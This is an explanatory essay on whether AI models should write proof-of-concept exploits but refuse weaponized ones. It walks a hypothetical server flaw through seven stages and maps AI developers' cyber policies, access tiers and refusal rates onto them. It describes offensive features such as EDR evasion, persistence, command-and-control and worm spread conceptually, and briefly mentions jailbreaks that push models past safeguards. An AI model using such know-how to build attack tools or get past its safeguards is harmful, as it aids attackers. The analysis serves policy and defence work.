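# Proof-of-concept versus weaponized exploit as a line for AI code generation

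## The stages from a crash to a deployable attack tool

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually write a short program, called a proof-of-concept (PoC), to show that the flaw is real. Criminals and intelligence services write programs that use the same kinds of flaw to attack other people's machines, and a program fit for that use is called a weaponized exploit. Researchers have long relied on this distinction when deciding what to publish. Companies that develop AI models now face it in another form, because people ask their models to write both kinds of program.

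One possible rule, the feature-based line, is for the model to write the demonstration but refuse the features that make it a weapon: a reliable harmful payload, ways to avoid detection, a means of surviving a clean-up, and the ability to spread. The rule is attractive because security work is dual use. The same code and knowledge serve defenders and attackers, so a model that refused all of it would fail defenders too. But the rule assumes that a demonstration can be clearly distinguished from a weapon, and there are several stages between them.

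### One flaw, taken through seven stages

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make a program do something its owner did not intend. Suppose a company sells a file-transfer server, a program that other firms run on an internet-facing machine so their customers can send them large files. The server copies the name of each incoming file into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that the name fits. A name that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where the server keeps data it needs to run. The sender does not have to log in first.

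An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect. Here it would be the over-long name and the script that sends it. The payload is what runs on the target after the exploit works, and it can be anything from a command that opens the calculator to ransomware. Seven stages separate the first sign of a problem in the file-transfer server from a tool that an attacker could release and leave to run unattended.

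1. Crash. A script sends the over-long name and the server stops. Customers cannot send files until someone restarts it, so even this much would serve a saboteur. CISA (2022), the US government's cybersecurity agency, counts such a denial of service as limited control over the vulnerable software in its guide to ranking vulnerabilities. The person who found the flaw needs the script in order to report it, and the server's maker needs it to reproduce the fault and to check the repair.

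2. Controlled effect. The script now produces the same result every time, and its author chooses the result, for example by altering one particular value in the server's memory. An accident has become something that a person can steer. The maker's engineers use this evidence to judge how urgent the repair is.

3. Code execution on one known build. The script makes the server run a command that its author picked, by custom a harmless one. It works against the exact version on the author's test machine and may well fail on any other. Researchers use it to settle disputes about severity. Defenders use it to test whether their monitoring would notice the attack.

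4. Reliable execution across versions. The exploit now succeeds against most of the installations that exist in the world, with their usual defences switched on. Penetration testers, whom firms pay to break into their networks with permission, have a plain need for this, since a client's machines rarely match the laboratory's and a failed attempt can knock over a server on which the client's business depends.

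5. Harmful payload. In place of the calculator, the exploit delivers something that copies out the stored files, encrypts them for ransom or gives a stranger control of the machine. Testers have a use for remote control, within the limits of a contract. It is much harder to name an honest customer for the version that encrypts files and demands money, though firms that sell protection against ransomware do test their products on imitations of it.

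6. Evasion, persistence and command and control. The code now hides from endpoint detection (EDR), which is software that watches a machine's behaviour for signs of attack. It survives a restart or a clean-up, which is what persistence means, and it takes orders over a command-and-control (C2) channel. The legitimate users are red teams, testers who imitate a determined intruder for weeks to find out whether the client's own defenders notice, and the makers of detection products.

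7. Automated spread. The code finds other file-transfer servers and infects them without a person directing each step. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* uses the word wormability for this capacity to pass from machine to machine without user interaction. Researchers study worms inside closed networks. On an open network nobody can have permission from every owner whose machine the code may reach.

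Attackers do not have to follow these stages in order. An attacker who knows exactly which build a single victim runs can attach a harmful payload at stage 3 and skip the reliability work. The hiding and remote-control code of stage 6 works just as well for an intruder who got in with a stolen password instead of an exploit.

The distance also depends partly on the flaw rather than on anyone's code. To decide whether attackers could automate exploitation of a vulnerability, CISA asks analysts to look for a barrier at each of four steps (finding targets, preparing the weapon, delivering it, triggering the flaw). One effective barrier is enough for a "no". A flaw that lets a stranger run commands without logging in, as the file-transfer flaw does, will probably get a "yes". So a stage 3 script for this server is closer to being a worm than an equally crude stage 3 script for a program that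 requires a password would be.

### Two words without fixed edges

People in the field use "PoC" for anything from stage 1 to stage 4. VulnCheck's *Knowledge Base*, the glossary of a company that sells exploit data, defines a PoC as an exploit that demonstrates triggering the vulnerability and may not work against most targets. A crash script meets that definition. The same glossary defines a remote-code-execution exploit as a proof-of-concept that runs code on the target, which is stage 3. CISA's guide gives Metasploit as a typical source of public PoCs. Metasploit is a widely used penetration-testing toolkit with ready-made exploits and interchangeable payloads, so its better modules belong at stage 4 at least. The guide also lists Wireshark, an ordinary program for inspecting network traffic, as a PoC for one class of attack on local networks.

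Some types of flaw can count as having a PoC without anyone writing one, because the method of exploiting them is common knowledge. *Exploitation*, a page from CERT/CC, the vulnerability-coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists types that analysts may mark this way from the description alone, including a password that the maker built into the product and never changed.

Other definitions are based on purpose. Bain, in *Understanding Exploit Proof-of-Concept*, calls PoCs benign attacks that researchers publish to illustrate what a threat actor could do. That may fairly describe most people who write PoCs, but it doesn't help classify code when the author is unknown or when a model wrote it for a stranger.

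"Weaponized" has no agreed starting point either. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, uses "weaponization lifecycle" for the whole path from the announcement of a vulnerability onward, and lists non-malicious PoCs as the second step. VulnCheck counts an exploit as weaponized if it sits inside malware, if someone has reported its use in real attacks, or if it works reliably against all or most targets at the click of a button. The last test corresponds to stage 4. The test of reported use can apply at any stage, so a clumsy script can become weaponized without any change to its code once someone reports its use in an attack.

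An older meaning of weaponization comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, in which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence company Lockheed Martin set out the "kill chain", a model of intrusions. As quoted by Corelight, a network-monitoring company, the paper defines weaponization as joining an exploit to a remote access trojan (a program that gives an outsider control of the machine) in one deliverable package. By that definition, weaponization starts at stage 5 and extends partway into stage 6.

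In a Mastodon thread, *Please nitpick the following*, the security specialist Adam Shostack asked colleagues to correct his wording or name an authority such as NIST (the US standards institute) or CISA. His draft said that a PoC may develop into an exploit, which becomes weaponized once it is production-ready, either because it is reliable or because it is part of an attack framework. The computer scientist Matt Blaze replied that this implied a progression that malicious exploits need not follow, since a PoC is only one route to them. He added that some people dislike the word "weaponize", and suggested "fieldable". One thread is weak evidence about a profession, but the fact that a specialist of long standing had to ask suggests that the terms are not settled.

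### The CVSS levels

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard for rating the severity of vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, comes closest to an official definition. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident-response teams, owns and updates the standard. Version 3.1 includes a measure called Exploit Code Maturity, which has four levels.

- Unproven: no exploit code is available, or the exploit is theoretical.
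- Proof-of-Concept: code is available, but it does not work in all situations and may need substantial modification by a skilled attacker.
- Functional: the code works in most situations where the vulnerability exists.
- High: the code works in every situation or already spreads by itself, or else attackers need no code and the manual method is widely known.

On the seven-stage scale, Proof-of-Concept covers roughly stages 1 to 3 and Functional is stage 4. High covers stage 7 and any exploit that has become a reliable, widely available and easy tool. Stages 5 and 6 have no level of their own. The four definitions don't cover whether the payload does harm, whether the code hides, or whether it survives a restart, which are among the features that the feature-based line depends on. The definition of Proof-of-Concept also depends on how much skilled work remains. If a machine can do that work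 cheaply, code that fits the definition today is closer to an attack than the same code was when FIRST wrote the definition.

The levels also make little difference to the score. Version 3.1 multiplies the flaw's basic severity by 0.91 for Unproven, 0.94 for Proof-of-Concept, 0.97 for Functional and 1 for High, and rounds the result up to one decimal place. The file-transfer flaw, which can give a stranger complete control of the server over the internet without logging in, has a basic severity of 9.8. With the standard's other adjustments at their neutral values, it scores 9.0 while the exploit is theoretical, 9.3 with a PoC in circulation, 9.6 with a functional exploit and 9.8 with a worm spreading. All four scores are in the standard's Critical band.

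A related measure, Report Confidence, shows why defenders want working code. An intermittent crash that nobody can reproduce is rated Unknown, the lowest value. A PoC exploit can raise the rating to Reasonable, and functional reproduction, which a functional exploit may provide, is one way to reach Confirmed. A software maker that receives only a crash report therefore has reason to give it the lowest priority.

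Version 4.0 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* replaces the four levels with three and drops the word "code" from the measure's name, which becomes Exploit Maturity. VulDB's *Ausnutzbarkeit*, a vulnerability database's help page, describes the new measure as merely similar-sounding. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* sets out the old and new wordings together, and they differ considerably. Unreported now means that nobody knows of public PoC code, attempted attacks or tools that simplify an attack. Proof-of-Concept means that PoC code is public but no attempted attacks or such tools are known. Attacked means that someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or that a toolkit for simplifying attacks exists, publicly or privately. If an analyst has no reliable information, the score assumes Attacked.

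Both versions are defined as measuring how likely someone is to attack the vulnerability, which can change overnight even if no script does. Version 4.0 no longer covers how well the code works. It also has no value to assign to a script that one person holds privately, as is usually the case with code a model has just written for a user. The standard helps firms decide what to repair first, as intended, but it was not designed to assess a single piece of code.

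A reliable Metasploit module for the file-transfer flaw, which nobody has yet reported in a real attack, shows how far the schemes diverge.

| Scheme | Label for the module | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck glossary | Weaponized | Works reliably against most targets |
| CISA guide | Public PoC | Metasploit is a typical source of PoCs |
| CVSS 3.1 | Functional or High | Works in most or all situations |
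| CVSS 4.0 | Attacked | An exploit toolkit contains it |

When VulnCheck automatically fills in CISA's categories, its "Public PoC" value includes the exploits that its own glossary calls weaponized. If a developer tells a model to permit PoCs and refuse weaponized exploits without defining those terms, both instructions can apply to the same file.

### How a model can decline

Wherever developers draw the line, they have three main kinds of safeguard to enforce it. One is refusal training, which changes the model itself. The developer trains the model on examples of unwanted requests paired with suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining such requests, until it tends to decline similar ones it has never seen. Whether the model refuses then depends on the conversation, including what the user claims about who they are and why they are asking.

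A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests, outputs or tool calls and flags or blocks some of them. Tool calls are the commands a model issues in an agentic coding environment, where it writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. The developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model, and can make it stricter on some subjects than on others. Like the main model, a classifier can wrongly block a defender's crash script or wrongly allow an attacker's payload.

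At the account level, a developer can check identities, limit certain capabilities to vetted security firms, look for patterns across weeks of use, and close accounts. These measures can draw on information that no single request contains, such as the user's employer or the previous day's requests. They lose most of their effect when a person runs a downloaded model on their own hardware, because the developer sees no account.

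Each of these tools needs an instruction about what to block. For the file-transfer server, the instruction could set the cutoff anywhere from the crash script to the worm, or it could depend only on who wants the code. At which stage, if any, should a model stop?

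## How AI developers' policies word the boundary

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both published detailed limits on the exploit code their models should write. Their most capable general-purpose models refuse to give ordinary users a working exploit, even a harmless one that opens the calculator. Both companies relax these limits for people whose identity and work they have checked. The distinction between a proof of concept and a weaponized exploit remains mostly in the rules for those vetted users.

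### Anthropic's four categories

When Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5, it published the four categories of cybersecurity activity that it trains the model's safety classifiers to tell apart: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. An activity is prohibited if it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. High-risk dual use covers everyday work by security professionals that looks the same when a criminal does it, so the difference lies in who does the work and who authorized it. Fable 5 blocks both. Anthropic says the block on high-risk dual use is temporary, until it has better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

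One entry under high-risk dual use, "Exploit development and weaponization", explicitly includes the kind of memory-corruption work needed to exploit the file-transfer flaw. Stages 2, 3 and 4 of that example therefore fall under a single entry, and the classifier blocks a script whether it is a demonstration or a reliable attack tool. Anthropic adds that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from a public report or a patch.

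Stage 1, the crash script, is harder to place. Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find, and a crash script is an ordinary way to show that a vulnerability exists. But the script also stops the server, and the prohibited category includes denial of service, so the category depends on whose server the user means to stop.

Anthropic prohibits most of the upper stages, including ransomware, the removal of stolen data, antivirus and EDR bypass, log tampering, command and control, remote access trojans, worms and "self-spreading mechanisms". The exception is persistence, which Anthropic puts under high-risk dual use, along with privilege escalation (gaining more rights on a machine) and lateral movement (passing from one machine to others on the same network). This splits stage 6 between two categories that overlap, because code that survives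 a restart and lets an outsider back in is a backdoor, and the prohibited entry on malware includes backdoors.

The list also covers work before stage 1. Anthropic aims to block "high-uplift" vulnerability finding, meaning the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot find. This limit moves as other companies' models improve. On the same page, Anthropic proposes a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell that month would rate as serious, but the same output would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

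"Ease of weaponization" on that scale measures how much effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. The same page therefore uses "weaponization" in two senses, and neither separates a PoC from a finished exploit.

In practice, Fable 5's classifiers block more requests than the categories suggest. Anthropic set them to block a large fraction of low-risk requests, and some benign ones, so that fewer high-risk requests get through. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger than for previous models.

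### Validation in one tier, development in another

Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes three access tiers that the company announced on 6 October 2026 for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The tiers don't cover Fable, the model for which Anthropic wrote the four categories, so a tester whose request Fable blocks would have to switch models even after approval.

- Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis, detection engineering, and "vulnerability triage and validation". Individuals can apply, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters (people who report flaws to companies for a reward).
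- Red Team Access covers authorized penetration testing, adversary emulation, offensive tool development and exploit development. Only organizations can apply, and each may enrol up to 75 people.
- Specialized Access covers authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and research into what Anthropic calls the highest-severity techniques. The limit is 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

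Anthropic's wording reflects the PoC distinction most clearly here. A defender who needs to know whether a flaw is real applies for one tier, and a team that builds exploits applies for a stricter one. But the page does not define validation. Someone validating the file-transfer flaw could stop at the crash or go on to write the stage 3 script, which is exploit development by any ordinary reading. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warned that exploit validation on the generally available models "may be interrupted by our safety classifiers". The current version still gives validating exploits as an example of work that may require the program, but does not assign it to a tier.

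Applicants for Red Team Access submit evidence of who they are and what they have permission to test. An in-house team must prove that its company runs a real security program and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can submit an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a vulnerability. Approval covers work on the organization's own systems. Anthropic requires a separate application for client work, so a penetration-testing company needs two approvals.

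Anthropic bans a short list of activities in every tier: destroying data or devices on a large scale, denial of service, damage in the physical world, extortion, election interference, and any request whose malicious purpose the user has stated. All of these are outcomes or intentions. The list omits evasion, persistence, command and control, and self-propagation, which the feature-based line would rule out. Anthropic presents the list as examples and says that its general Usage Policy still applies in full, so these features aren't automatically allowed. But the omission suggests that once Anthropic has vetted a user, it cares more about what the user does with the code than about which features the code has.

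### OpenAI's taxonomy of February 2026

OpenAI came closer to the feature-based line than Anthropic, at least for a time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, accompanied the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its own risk framework. The card sorts requests into three kinds.

- Low-risk dual use: instructions, code or agent actions with a legitimate or educational purpose that could plausibly help an attacker.
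- High-risk dual use: complex exploitation techniques, vulnerability research by agents, large-scale scanning, or the use of attack frameworks against hardened systems, so long as nobody is stealing data, deploying malware or destroying anything.
- Harmful actions: help with unauthorized or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as executable malware, credential theft, removal of data or chained exploitation, which means combining several flaws in one attack.

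The boundary between high-risk and low-risk dual use depends on difficulty and on how well defended the target is. A simple stage 3 script for a poorly protected file-transfer server could count as low-risk, while an equally harmless demonstration against a modern browser would count as high-risk. The top category includes some of the features that make an exploit a weapon, because malware and data theft are payloads. Chained exploitation fits less well there, because a researcher may need to chain several flaws just to open the calculator through a well-defended browser as an honest demonstration.

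OpenAI used the taxonomy to train the model and to run a monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second model decided which category, if any, each one belonged to. The card gives two accounts of what an unvetted user would get. In its outline of the safeguards, OpenAI writes that logged-in users would have the high-risk capabilities by default, with monitoring, and would have to verify their identity if they used them often. In its description of the training, it writes that the model would give the most helpful answer it could while leaving out the high-risk information. The first account puts the line between dual use and harm, roughly where the feature-based line would fall, while the second puts it much lower because the model would withhold the high-risk information.

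Two broader texts apply to everyone. OpenAI's general Usage Policies forbid destroying, compromising or breaching another's system, "including malicious or abusive cyber activity". Its Cyber Abuse Policy, which vetted users must accept, covers any compromise of an information system. The definition on OpenAI's help page also includes dual-use work carried out "with malicious intent, without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". That definition depends entirely on intent and permission, so it covers a crash script aimed at a stranger's server but not a self-hiding implant that a client has commissioned.

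### What GPT-6 Astra refuses

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that this means the model can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the general release will review code for security and patch it but will refuse to create proof-of-concept exploits, so the boundary rules out proofs of concept as well as weaponized exploits.

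OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed several kinds of security task, first with the default safeguards and then with Daybreak Blue, the lower of two access levels for vetted users. The higher level, Daybreak Red, includes specialized models, among them GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports tests of that model on "advanced" requests such as developing exploit chains, bypassing authentication and escalating privileges.

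| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Blue | GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating PoC exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% | – |
| Cyber red-teaming | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% | – |
| Advanced requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% | 95.0% |

OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the figures don't show what stage a PoC had to reach to count. Even so, the pattern is strong. Vetting at the Blue level changed near-total refusal of demonstrations to near-total compliance, but refusal of exploit chains barely changed until a different model was used.

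The reason is probably that OpenAI blocks the two in different places. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Blue gave users GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, the safeguards that sit outside the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* adds that Sol would still refuse some highly dual-use requests without those guardrails, such as penetration testing on live systems. If removing the outer safeguards allows PoCs but not exploit chains, then OpenAI limits PoCs mainly with classifiers and chains mainly through refusal training. It can switch off the classifiers for one customer but not the refusal training, though it did train GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less.

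The Astra system card describes chained exploit development and large-scale vulnerability research by agents as dual-use help that OpenAI restricts "for users outside of our trusted access program". In February, the company had listed chained exploitation on other people's systems among the harmful actions. The two phrases differ slightly, since the first covers writing an exploit chain and the second covers using one on someone else's system, but OpenAI has moved the activity from what it refuses towards what it reserves for vetted users.

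OpenAI also trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary than the default, which it can turn on for accounts it considers risky. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard policy allows. If monitors flag a user's conversations, that user may lose help that others still get for the same request.

### Changes in the wording of Daybreak

OpenAI has changed its description of the levels several times. In June 2026, when the specialized model was GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI assigned "vulnerability triaging and validation" to the middle level and exploit development to the top one, a division similar to the one Anthropic adopted in October. OpenAI also put exploit validation at the top in June, which separated confirming that a flaw exists (stages 1 and 2) from confirming that someone can exploit it (stage 3). This distinction is finer than the one between a PoC and a weapon.

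By 21 November OpenAI listed "proof-of-concept exploit development" under Daybreak Red, together with exploit-chain validation, penetration testing and red teaming. Blue kept vulnerability triage and patch validation. This wording puts PoC development at the same level as exploit-chain validation, which conflicts with the September tests, where Blue alone was enough for nine out of ten PoC requests. OpenAI had explained the September result by saying it let defenders "validate and prioritize" vulnerabilities.

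The 30 November version omits the phrase. OpenAI now describes Red as being for "advanced, authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research", which could cover nearly anything from stage 3 upward. A list of models gives more exact information. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna refuse less under Blue. GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards under Blue unless the user belongs to an organization that OpenAI has approved for Red, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra relaxes them only under Red itself. The 92% in the September card therefore doesn't describe what a defender with only Blue approval now gets from Astra. A vetted defender's access to a PoC depends on the model's capability as well as the request.

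### The policies on the seven stages

Neither company uses the seven stages, so matching their wording to the stages takes some interpretation. The table below shows the rough match for the file-transfer flaw. The Daybreak column combines the September tests with the November descriptions.

| Stage | Claude Fable 5 classifiers | Claude access tiers | GPT-5.3-Codex taxonomy | Daybreak levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
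| 1. Crash | Low-risk dual use, or prohibited as denial of service | Defense | Low-risk dual use | Blue |
| 2. Controlled effect | High-risk dual use | Defense | Low-risk or high-risk dual use | Blue |
| 3. Code execution on one build | High-risk dual use | Defense or Red Team | Low-risk or high-risk dual use | Blue in the tests, Red in the text of 21 November |
| 4. Reliable execution | High-risk dual use | Red Team | High-risk dual use | Red |
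| 5. Harmful payload | Prohibited | Remote control probably Red Team; extortion banned in all tiers | Harmful action | Remote control probably Red |
| 6. Evasion, persistence, C2 | Persistence high-risk; evasion and C2 prohibited | Probably Red Team | Evasion testing for vetted users; malware a harmful action | Probably Red |
| 7. Automated spread | Prohibited | No specific mention | Harmful action | No specific mention |

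The entries for stage 7 are the least certain. In the Astra card, OpenAI names a wormable exploit against a widely deployed system as one of three catastrophic scenarios that its safeguards must prevent. It also says that its trusted-access programs do not permit "the highest-risk categories of assistance", which very likely include help with a worm.

### Evasion as abuse and as a service

Both companies treat evasion as a sign of criminal use, but both also have customers who need it. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation*, an October 2025 case study, describes how the company banned accounts that were using ChatGPT to build malware, including features to evade detection. Four months later, in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI listed "Detection Evasion and Bypass Investigation" among the uses that its trusted-access program supports. The code in the two cases could be identical, since a red team tests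 a client's EDR by trying to evade it.

OpenAI's position is consistent if authorization decides the matter, as its Cyber Abuse Policy implies. The banned accounts appeared to belong to Russian-speaking criminal groups, and OpenAI had seen their owners post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for such groups, so the evidence against them went well beyond the code. OpenAI also forbids vetted users from activity that harms others or exceeds their authority, even if they frame it as testing, and warns that participants who frequently seek harmful-action functionality may lose access. A hidden implant is close to executable malware, so that warning may apply to a red team that requests one for the very work OpenAI admitted it to do.

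Anthropic's policy on defense evasion varies by model. It prohibits the technique on Fable 5 even though it concedes that defenders regularly use it, citing its high potential for harm and frequent appearance in real attacks. On the other models, Red Team Access includes adversary emulation, and a team would probably struggle to emulate a capable intruder for weeks without evasion or a C2 channel. Anthropic has therefore probably relaxed the prohibition for that tier, though its published wording doesn't confirm this.

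### A border between tiers

One reading is that the PoC distinction now serves mainly to separate access tiers, with validation on one side and development on the other, and much less to separate answering from refusing. OpenAI's June wording and Anthropic's October wording both fit this reading. The September figures fit it better, because GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access completed 90% of PoC requests and 2% of advanced ones.

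The policies' boundary does not reliably fall between a demonstration and a weapon. OpenAI's November text restricted PoC development, and Anthropic's "exploit development", read literally, would include a harmless stage 3 script. "Validation" seems to mean whatever proof a defender needs to decide on a repair, which might be a crash in one case and full code execution in another.

Developers still refuse some requests, but the point where refusal begins has moved and now depends on how thoroughly the user has been vetted. For unvetted users of Fable 5 or Astra, refusal begins before the PoC, while for the most thoroughly vetted users it remains for outcomes such as extortion and mass destruction, which a developer can often recognize only from the target or the stated purpose. The feature-based line would fall between these two points. GPT-5.3-Codex, on the more permissive account of its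 safeguards, is the only model here whose default came near that line. Two companies are a narrow basis for a claim about the industry.

These rules most restrict independent researchers, who have traditionally written many of the public PoCs. Both companies reserve their offensive tiers for organizations, although OpenAI mentions some exceptions. A lone researcher who finds the file-transfer flaw can apply only for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. With Daybreak Blue enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol would probably write the script that opens the calculator, but Astra would probably refuse.

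## The case for allowing demonstrations and refusing weapon features

Security researchers arrived at something close to the feature-based line before AI code generation existed, while arguing about which code to publish. Supporters of the line can cite more than two decades in which researchers openly shared demonstrations but condemned ready-made attack tools.

### Why researchers publish exploit code

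In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw usually told only the software's maker. Schneier (2001), a security specialist, recalled in his newsletter that makers therefore had little reason to hurry, some threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and many flaws stayed open for years. CERT/CC, founded in 1988, collected such reports but published nothing until a fix existed. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing all the details of a flaw, often with code.

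Schneier thought the code was essential because a maker could deny a vague report and call a detailed one theoretical, but a working program was much harder to dismiss. The program also let outsiders check whether a patch had closed the hole. He cited Niels Ferguson, who found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video but withheld publication because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical, and customers could not judge who was right. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, argued similarly in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015) that without a working exploit, researchers can no more claim that a flaw exists than a physicist can claim a phenomenon without a successful experiment.

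Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the opposing case in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He blamed published exploit instructions for five recent computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda. The worms used the published techniques, and some used the same file names and exploit code. He also argued that administrators didn't need these instructions, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Publishing them hadn't persuaded people to install patches either, even though some patches had been available for a year before the worms spread.

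Culp wrote that the people who wrote the worms had "needed help" and that the security community gave it to them. The copied code is good evidence that the worm writers used what researchers had published, though it doesn't show that they would have failed without it. Culp expected skilled criminals to keep writing worms even if publication stopped, but he wanted to make it harder for novices. He asked the profession to "draw a line", and he accepted diagnostic tools if they did no damage and only a legitimate administrator could use them.

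Schneier defended full disclosure against Culp but agreed with him about ready-made attack tools. He argued that writing demonstration code helps people design secure systems, whereas distributing easy-to-use exploits is irresponsible and possibly criminal because it lets people exploit flaws they don't understand. He admitted that the distinction was "not clear-cut" and that sometimes the difference was only marketing. L0phtCrack, for instance, began as a hacker's program for breaking weak passwords, and its makers later sold a version to network administrators for finding them. When in doubt, Schneier preferred to release the information even if criminals got it too.

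Coordinated disclosure, a compromise on timing, developed alongside this rough agreement on content. The researcher tells the maker first and publishes after a deadline, which was 45 days at CERT/CC in 2001. In a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier called advance notice normal procedure but argued it works only while makers fear full publication. Researchers still disagree about whether to withhold exploit code longer than news of the flaw. Dark Reading's *An Argument for Coordinated Disclosure of New Exploits* criticizes security companies that raced to publish exploits for a flaw in the ScreenConnect software, some within two days of its announcement, before customers had time to patch.

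### The ProxyLogon code on GitHub

The best-known modern dispute over a PoC began on 2 March 2021, when Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was attacking its Exchange email servers through four zero-days (vulnerabilities that the software's maker had not known about). Researchers called the flaws ProxyLogon. Microsoft issued patches, but other attackers joined in. According to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*, at least ten advanced hacking groups used the flaws, and as many as 100,000 servers were infected within weeks.

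The following week Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, posted a PoC on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. The Register described it as a 169-line file that fell short of a functioning exploit. Jang had left errors in it on purpose, which made it a defanged PoC, a demonstration with a harmless payload or with a working part left out. However, Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on Github* reports that three researchers found the code worked after some adjustments. Malwarebytes (2021), a security company, adds that with slight changes the code could install web shells, scripts that let an outsider control a server through a web page.

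GitHub removed the file within hours. It acknowledged that PoCs have educational and research value but said this one concerned a recently disclosed vulnerability under active attack. Jang accepted the removal and said he had published the file to give people a last chance to patch.

Others were angrier that GitHub had removed the Exchange exploit. A patch already existed, and they complained that GitHub had tolerated PoCs for patched flaws in other companies' products. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, began looking at leaving GitHub, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Yanks Exchange Server Exploit Proof Of Concept Code From GitHub*. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that a public PoC can give organizations the incentive they need to patch. Matt Graeber of Red Canary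 replied that researchers could study the exploit privately and publish defensive measures instead.

*GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, from Tenable, which sells vulnerability-management software, stressed that defenders could no longer analyse the code on GitHub to work out mitigations and detections, while attackers kept breaking into servers. Malwarebytes expected the code to resurface elsewhere but had some sympathy for Microsoft, because tens of thousands of servers still lacked the patch.

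GitHub then rewrote its rules in public. Hanley (2021), in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware*, proposed separating "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" that supports research. The draft drew objections, and he later conceded that some of the older language could seem hostile to dual-use projects. He announced the final version in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). Under it, GitHub explicitly permits dual-use security code and assumes that its authors mean well, but forbids using the platform in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss.

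The policy lets GitHub restrict dual-use code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an attack is using the site to deliver the code. GitHub usually does this by requiring a login, and authors can appeal. Nothing in the accounts of Jang's file suggests that attackers were fetching it from GitHub, so the new wording would probably make a similar removal harder to justify.

GitHub's policy supports allowing demonstrations but gives little support for refusing weapon features, because it restricts how people use code rather than what the code contains. GitHub welcomes content for research into malware as well as exploits. It bans managing command-and-control servers from the platform, but someone who posts the source code of such a server for research appears to be within the rules.

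### Wassenaar and the attempt to define the features in law

Governments had already tried to draw a line based on features. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, then 41, that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. It cannot bind its members, who pass their own rules. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces its "intrusion software" controls to the Arab Spring, when repressive governments used Western products to spy on dissidents. Britain and France negotiated the controls in 2013.

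Under the definition, intrusion software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid monitoring tools or defeat protective countermeasures. It also had to either extract or alter data, or change a program's "standard execution path" so that it would run instructions from outside. Technical notes in cyberwar.nl's *“Intrusion software” now export-controlled as “dual-use” under Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) list antivirus and endpoint security products among the monitoring tools. Countermeasures include randomizing memory addresses, a common defence against memory-corruption exploits.

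For the file-transfer flaw, the definition would cover a stage 6 weapon, such as an implant that hides from EDR and copies out files. It would probably also cover a harmless stage 3 demonstration, such as a script that only opens the calculator, if the script had to defeat memory randomization to do so.

The drafters knew that exploits had legitimate uses, so they left intrusion software itself uncontrolled. The licence requirement applied to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, and to technology for developing it. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security that the controls targeted commercial surveillance systems such as FinFisher and were not meant to restrict the exploits and rootkits (tools that hide an intruder's presence on a machine) that researchers use. Just Security doubted that anyone could separate a rootkit from the code that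 installs it or communicates with it.

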